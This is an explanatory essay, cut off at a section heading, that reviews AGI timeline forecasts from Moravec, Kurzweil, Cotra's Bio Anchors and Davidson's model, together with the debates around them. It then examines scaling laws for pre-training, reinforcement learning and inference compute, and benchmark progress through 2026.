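Moravec described a shortage of computing power in a 1976 essay. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed (Yudkowsky, 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). The fastest supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but AGI had not appeared by 2010.

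In his 1998 paper, Moravec worked out the brain's speed from the retina. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so it does the work of

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, ten times his 1988 figure.

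That last step assumes that brain tissue planning a holiday does as much useful computation as the same amount of tissue detecting edges. Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. Deep Blue roughly matched Kasparov, and Moravec estimated that its chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with a thirtieth of the brain's speed. The two estimates fit together if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If he had estimated the brain's speed to be 30 times higher, a fraction of about one in 1,000 would have sounded just as plausible.

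The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target. He based his forecast on when a computer that met the target would cost about $1,000, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million computer imitating one person. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 million instructions a second to work with, which was too slow by a factor of 200,000. Closing that gap takes 17.6 doublings, or 26 years at 18 months per doubling, which agrees with his forecast of the 2020s.

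The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, at a list price of about $2,000, or around $1,000 in 1998 money. (An instruction and a FLOP aren't quite the same, but the difference is small for an estimate this rough.) Nobody has AGI running on one, but Moravec thought machines might need another half century to match people at the hardest skills, including social interaction and hand-eye coordination.

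Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, went further and wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His best evidence was an explanation of why AI hadn't improved along with computers, which had puzzled him in 1976. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets pushed AI researchers onto cheaper machines, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions a second. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs that could read text and recognize speech soon followed.

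Programs for reading printed letters changed as the trade-off claim predicts. When common computers ran 10 million instructions a second, programmers built detectors for parts of letters by hand. When computers were ten times faster, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. But learning methods were also improving.

Moravec based his date only on the speed needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one. He did expect manufacturers to train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results. A machine with his target speed would take about 160,000 years to repeat the training run in the illustration above, and the factory computer would take about 160 years.

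The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2001 with a requirement 200 times as high, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. The 2025 graphics card is still about 200 times too slow at ordinary precision, although the low-precision arithmetic common in AI narrows the gap. He predicted human-level AI for 2029.

Kurzweil also extended the curve to 2049, when he predicted $1,000 would buy ten billion times the computing power of a brain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would stay the same once AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep it on track. He may have expected chips to become so much harder to improve that faster research would only offset the difficulty, but a curve fitted to the work of human engineers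 can't show that the two would cancel out.

### Cotra counts the training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, added training compute to the calculation in 2020. Her report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the required compute using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

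One low estimate of the computation AGI needs is the amount a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run in the illustration used 500 times as much without producing AGI. If the figure for the brain is about right, present methods get much less out of each operation than a child's brain does, and part of what is still missing is insight into how to build AGI.

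The highest anchor, evolution, adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived on the way to modern humans. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Nematode worms are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal in the calculation.

Between these extremes, Cotra considered training a neural network about as large as a brain with the methods of 2020. In simplified form, the compute required is

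FLOP per second of activity × seconds per training example × number of examples

If a network uses roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and needs 10¹³ examples lasting one second each, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If the network has to work for a day, or nearly 10⁵ seconds, before anyone can tell whether it did well, training takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. If the wait is a year, training takes about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. At the illustration's rate of 15-fold a year, going from one second to one year delays the crossing by more than six years.

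Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, then combined them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the report. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

By 2026 forecasters could compare her growth rates with measurements. Alexander reports that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. He describes the distance to AGI in her model as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 21.6 years from 2020. At 10.7-fold it takes 11.7, which moves the crossing from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

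On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that shortfall came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year instead of 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that label photographs. The most efficient program of 2019 needed 1/44 of the training compute that AlexNet had used to reach the same accuracy in 2012, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, because researchers could not tune their methods to it directly, as they could to a photograph test.

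Her caution was reasonable, but she erred in the other direction. Even using the unadjusted 16 months would have removed only about a quarter of the shortfall. Alexander attributes this to methods improving slowly on an old, easy task, where the best ideas are already in use, and much faster at the frontier.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that admission in his criticism, but his main complaint was that the forecast amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that she had used single values for uncertain growth rates. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates. By 2026, many forecasters expected AGI so early that Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance of its arriving by then.

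### Davidson lets AI do some of the research

Unlike these forecasts, Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes AI's effect on how soon AGI arrives. It assumes that training AI with more effective compute lets it do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so as AI takes them over, effective compute grows faster and AI can do still more tasks.

Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute to do all of them. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, as in the illustration, this would take 3.4 years without help from AI, and less with it. According to Alexander, the research loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

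Davidson relied mostly on Cotra's anchors to estimate the computing power needed for full automation, and used about 10³⁶ FLOP. His feedback loop therefore changed how fast AI would approach full automation but did not reduce the uncertainty about how much computing power it would need.

John Crox updated the model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Faster growth alone moved his date only from 2040 to late 2034, although Alexander treats the 2030 result as evidence that Cotra's method would have worked with the right growth rates. The rest of the change came from Crox's guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated the remaining distance from there, which cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. He admitted the guess was hard to ground in evidence. His result agrees with other people's forecasts for 2030, but this doesn't test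 either one, since AGI hasn't arrived.

### Does a brain tell us what an algorithm needs?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argues that better estimates of growth rates could not fix these forecasters' method. He says the date depends on available computing power, on what people know about building minds, and on how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. He thinks "we know almost nothing" about the third, the trade-off curve. He accepts that available computing power will one day reach the amount required, but not that anyone can plot that requirement.

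Yudkowsky thinks a brain supplies one point that has little to do with the curve for human programmers. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use electricity so differently. He argues that a brain and an AGI will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them seems sensible only because people don't know how either would use it.

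Yudkowsky did point to one known difference between brains and chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once, while a chip can do a billion operations a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking its tasks in turn, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because some steps need the result of the step before. He was therefore confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses. This is a good reason not to treat the brain's computation as a minimum, but it is weak evidence about how much the first AGI will need, because its designers may be much less skilled. Yudkowsky agreed that the first AGI might use either more or less computation than a brain.

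He also questioned the factor a in the crossing formula. If better methods only divide the compute required, older methods should be able to do anything modern ones can, given enough extra compute. By his estimate, Cotra's halving time implied that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's 2016 program, which he found absurd. His example doesn't prove that the old methods would have failed at any scale, but it casts doubt on a small, constant multiplier for a decade that included the rise of deep learning.

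Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose, which was to give a rough latest date for AGI. Once some project can afford to train AGI by brute force, Karnofsky argued, somebody will probably do so or will already have found a cheaper method. If people invent better methods, as Yudkowsky expected, AGI will arrive earlier, which is consistent with the bound. Karnofsky also distinguished a bound from a precise forecast in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method's weaknesses.

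A bound of this kind is useful only if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. Calculations about brains could not settle this disagreement. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But their developers also added new kinds of training and let the models compute for longer before answering, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's narrower prediction about the exact design.

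Karnofsky was also unimpressed when Yudkowsky applied "Platt's Law" to Cotra's date. The law is the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow it closely, and that people who had studied Cotra's report held medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive for its time, even if AGI came decades after 2010, because most people then thought AI wasn't worth planning for. That is a fair defence of taking AGI seriously in 1988, but it is weak support for the retina calculation, since anyone who had guessed "a few decades" would have done as well.

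### How the forecasts have done

No system had clearly matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks by October 2026. The later forecasts therefore can't be judged yet, but their inputs can still be checked for accuracy.

| Forecast | What had to be reached | Date given | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second in a supercomputer | AGI about 2010 | Hardware early, AGI missed |
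| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 | Hardware in the 2020s | Roughly on time |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A self-improving seed AI | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 | Hardware in 2023 | Late |
| Cotra, 2020 | A weighted range of training compute | 50% by 2052 | Open, but effective compute grew much faster than assumed |
| Davidson, 2023 | Much the same range, with AI helping | Median 2043 | Open, with the same error in growth |

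The hardware forecasts did reasonably well. But AGI did not arrive when supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed, or when cheap machines reached his higher estimate. Brain-level speed was therefore not enough with what people knew at the time, though it could be enough for someone who knew more. These results do not show whether that speed is necessary.

In 2021 Yudkowsky counted his own missed date among the failed attempts to forecast AGI from biology. He declined to give a new numerical forecast, so his later position is harder to score than Cotra's. Alexander credits him with a good argument for expecting AGI before 2050: either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would look for a better method and find one.

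Alexander thinks deep learning is working and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened. Whether one has happened depends on what counts as a shift. From 2024, developers got large gains by having models reason at length before answering. Alexander treats this as a deviation from the trend that is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. But Cotra's model counts only training compute, and this technique improves ability by using more inference compute, so a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed part of the improvement.

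### From brains to measured progress

Cotra relied on comparisons with biology because the AI systems of 2020 offered little to measure. GPT-3 could write a paragraph but couldn't carry out a long piece of work, so forecasters could learn almost nothing from its performance about how much compute a day's work would take. By 2025, successive generations of systems could complete increasingly long software tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore used METR's time horizon in its model instead of a comparison with the brain.

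The group's model, published in late 2025, starts by estimating the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's entire programming staff, then extends the trend in horizons to that length. The basic extrapolation assumes a steady doubling time, so the model adjusts for slower growth in compute and research staff, for AI speeding up the research, and for the possibility that each doubling gets easier. Compute still matters because it drives the growth in horizons, but the model no longer uses an estimate of the brain's computing power.

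The requirement is still unknown, but it is now measured in working time. Alexander reports the group's guess that serious self-improvement needs a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As an illustration, a horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months would reach 120 hours (three 40-hour weeks) after about a year, and 500 hours (three months of full-time work) after about 20 months. The choice of requirement now moves the date by about eight months, compared with five years in the calculation at the start of this section.

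The narrower range is partly an artefact of how progress is measured. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the extrapolation begins at that length. The tasks also come mainly from software, where a computer can often check the answer, so a three-month horizon on them might not carry over to work such as managing a hospital. If the doubling time returns to the seven months of 2019–2025, both dates will be 75% further away.

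The forecast date also depends on how the model is built. The 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because it better accounted for how AI speeds up research, and less because of new evidence about AI systems.

These measures do allow frequent checks, which Moravec's forecast didn't. In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario with predictions for each stage of AI development. The group's review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's rapid takeoff to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

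Coding speed-up, meaning how much faster programmers work with AI, is closer to what these forecasters want to know than task length is, because a system could pass long tests and still save its users little time. But programmers are poor judges of their own speed-up. The group overestimated it in early 2025, before a METR experiment found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was only about as high as its original estimate for early 2025. Progress therefore looked far behind the forecast, mostly because the original estimate was too high.

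Measuring progress by revenue avoids some of this trouble, because customers have to judge a system worth paying for. By the group's figures, the leading AI companies took in about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that rate held, revenue would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that growth eventually levelled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector. Nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI, either, since a company could earn an enormous amount from AI that does half of all office work but can't learn the rest.

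## How reliably do AI systems improve when given more computing power?

Forecasts that rely on effective compute assume that AI systems keep getting better as developers add compute. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of compute. The researchers' knowledge stays the same from run to run, so these experiments are close to an ideal test of the trade-off claim. The results follow smooth curves, but they measure only how well a model predicts text, and AGI would have to do much more.

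### A formula for prediction error

An LLM's training starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers score its predictions with a measure called the loss. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the results over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of zero.

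Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

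The formula changed how developers spent their compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Dividing the compute this way raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by more than seven points, to 67.5%.

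The constants in the original Chinchilla scaling law are now out of date. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original authors later confirmed. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked the same chart and also found that the margin should be more than 40 times as wide. Neither check overturned the advice to increase parameters and data equally.

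| | Original fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.81 | 1.89 |

### What a hundredfold increase buys

The smaller budget in the table is Chinchilla's, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its loss is

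1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A budget 100 times as large pays for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so the loss becomes

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4%. A second would lower it by only another 0.039. Extra compute can reduce only the part of the loss above E, and halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, each halving takes 2.4 years and removes half as much as the one before.

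These returns diminish steeply, but they're predictable, at least within the range researchers have tested. Predicting results at much larger amounts of compute is harder. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the 2022 formula to only Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller-compute runs, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had matched the full set of runs well, but these predictions were noticeably worse, and they deteriorated as the gap in compute grew.

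Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between adjustments, predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they used to fit it. But their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly eight million times less than Grok 4's training run. Nobody has checked any of these formulas at the 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP in the crossing calculation.

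*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers train smaller models on far more text because those models are cheaper to run.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Between the two budgets above, a 100-fold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.9% to 15.2%, but this average includes many tokens that are easy for any model, such as the second half of a common word. Only a few tokens take real knowledge or reasoning, such as the last digit in a calculation.

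As an extreme case, suppose the whole improvement comes from one token in 50. The loss on those tokens then falls by 50 × 0.088, or 4.4, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 80. A model that gave the correct digit a 1% chance would now give it an 80% chance. Real improvements affect more tokens, but the average loss doesn't show which ones, so developers can't use it to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

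Benchmark scores add another distortion. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how quickly scores rise. They put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and its GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and an s of 5, GPT-4.5 would score about 18% and GPT-5 about 78%. On a much harder benchmark, both would score close to zero. The same improvement can therefore look like a breakthrough or like nothing at all.

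More computing power also improves some abilities more than others. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models trained with different amounts of compute. As compute grew, performance across academic subjects became more equal, but gaps between regional dialects of English widened or narrowed depending on each region's population. AGI has to be good at nearly everything, so its weakest areas matter more than its average performance, and they may improve slowest.

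### GPT-5 broke the pattern

GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was close to a pure test of more pre-training. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. The post estimates how much improvement to expect from that increase by comparing eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so methods had little time to change between them. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the Llama trend predicts.

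Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4, although some of that gain probably came from two years of better methods. GPT-5 scored another 0.56 higher, apparently with less training compute.

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

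Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. These include reinforcement learning (RL), usually with a program that rewards correct answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From about September 2024, new RL methods produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods achieve the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training.

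In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million with no loss of performance. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough, comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which the models that used the most training compute weren't reliably the best. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period.

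*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests that performance has become less tied to training compute in some subjects than in others. It estimates the best scores that developers can reach after post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute, then checks the estimates against later models. These best scores stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where later models kept scoring higher with the same amount of pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics because a program can check the answers.

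Compute may still have been important to GPT-5 during research and development, since Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and part of that money paid for experiments on how to make post-training work. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though less of it went into the final training run.

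### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

RL has scaling laws too, but they flatten out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The results fitted the formula

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

where C is the compute spent on RL, M is the amount that produces half of the total gain and b sets how steep the curve is.

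For example, if a model starts at 25%, its ceiling is 61%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and b is 1, it scores 43% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 58% after 100,000 and just under 61% after a million. The last tenfold increase adds only three points, and another would add almost nothing.

The ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of extra compute would have got the old version to 61%. Several other choices, including the order of the training problems, mainly affected how much compute it took to approach the ceiling. Extra compute can make up for not knowing the best option for those choices, but not for lacking a fix that raises the ceiling.

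Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours, though that is only a doubling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cautions that researchers can't reliably identify the ceiling unless a run lasts long enough to get near it.

Companies report more encouraging results. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), performance rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. Both companies were promoting their own models. The middle of an S-shaped curve also looks like a straight line, so these results don't show that performance is far from its ceiling.

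More pre-training seems to make reinforcement learning (RL) more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's loss after pre-training predicts how well it performs after RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger model that matched their smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. That figure excludes the extra compute needed to pre-train the larger model.

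Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) in one subject may not carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both families got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Predictions of later performance were also more reliable for some subjects than others.

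They also tested whether RL teaches models anything new. After RL, a model often solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, as if RL had made it use its most common approaches more and lose some rare ones that worked. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, RL raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. RL can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't do so reliably.

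Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the training compute of the original runs. The fitted laws were accurate, but in the game Craftax the best achievable results didn't follow one straight line throughout training. Extending the early trend would therefore have given wrong predictions for later results.

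### The cost of thinking longer

A reasoning model can also improve without further training if it uses more inference compute, for example by writing a longer chain of thought. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from inference compute with those from reinforcement learning (RL) compute, using charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. On a test of competition mathematics, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

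Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Before GPT-5, each new GPT model usually used 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Other researchers had estimated that using about 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same improvement. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching that improvement takes about a million times more RL compute.

So far, scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) has still added little to total training compute, because RL started so small. If RL compute grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, the total rises by only 9%. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI reported roughly equal amounts for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when RL could be scaled up with little extra compute was nearly over, and that further gains would have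 to come mostly from inference.

Using more compute at inference still improves a model's answers, but the cost is harder to spread across users than the cost of training, because every use adds to it. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so an answer that used to cost one cent would cost 30 cents.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, which made that score about three times cheaper despite the model's higher price per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about two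 years or less, although the newest capabilities would still be expensive.

Epoch AI also distrusts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its original charts and the charts had few data points. Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a slope, which better methods can change. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast as an older one on the same logarithmic scale. If OpenAI has achieved a similar improvement, the factor of 10,000 falls to about 100.

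### The case that scaling is running out

The 2022 formula shows why data could become a limit. The larger of the two computing budgets requires 14 trillion tokens, and each further hundredfold increase in computing power requires ten times as many. If developers ran out of text at 14 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.0324, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.850. That is slightly worse than the 1.848 that the next hundredfold increase would have reached with enough text. Developers have begun to train on the same text more than once, which postpones the problem.

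Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knows it will end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize far worse than people do, and that he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. If he's right, models need a better way of learning, and researchers can't find it from scaling curves, which measure how one way of learning performs at different sizes.

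Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more pessimistic about LLMs. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works and can't do so from text alone.

*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarizes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's case that small recent models outperform much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon, which has 180 billion. This is good evidence against judging models by their size, but weaker evidence against the value of compute, because Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, where N is parameters and D is training tokens, Llama had about a fifth of Falcon's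 training compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama still used less compute, so its better performance has to come from better data and methods.

### What happened in 2026

AI systems kept improving on hard benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, so it tests some of the generalization that Sutskever found lacking. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

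On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The model's training compute was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from how the testers ran it. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), though on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems. This large gain is little evidence for or against LeCun's objection, because RL works best in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check answers.

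The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. It uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale and combines many benchmarks, so no single one can distort it as much. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 had been 14 points a year. Predictions in 2024 that AI progress was about to flatten have so far been wrong, whether or not pre-training has run into problems.

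It's much harder to say how much of this progress came from compute. There seems to be no public estimate of the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026, and companies keep the details of their RL training confidential. Meta says its 2026 model Muse Spark can match its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute, but that comparison covers only pre-training. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Until someone can check whether it did, outsiders can't confidently credit the 2026 gains to compute.

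## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms?

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from computing power and how much from better algorithms, but researchers have tried to estimate this for earlier years, when developers published more about their training. Their estimates of compute's share range from less than half to nearly all of the progress. Some of the researchers disagree about the facts, but many are measuring different things.

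### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

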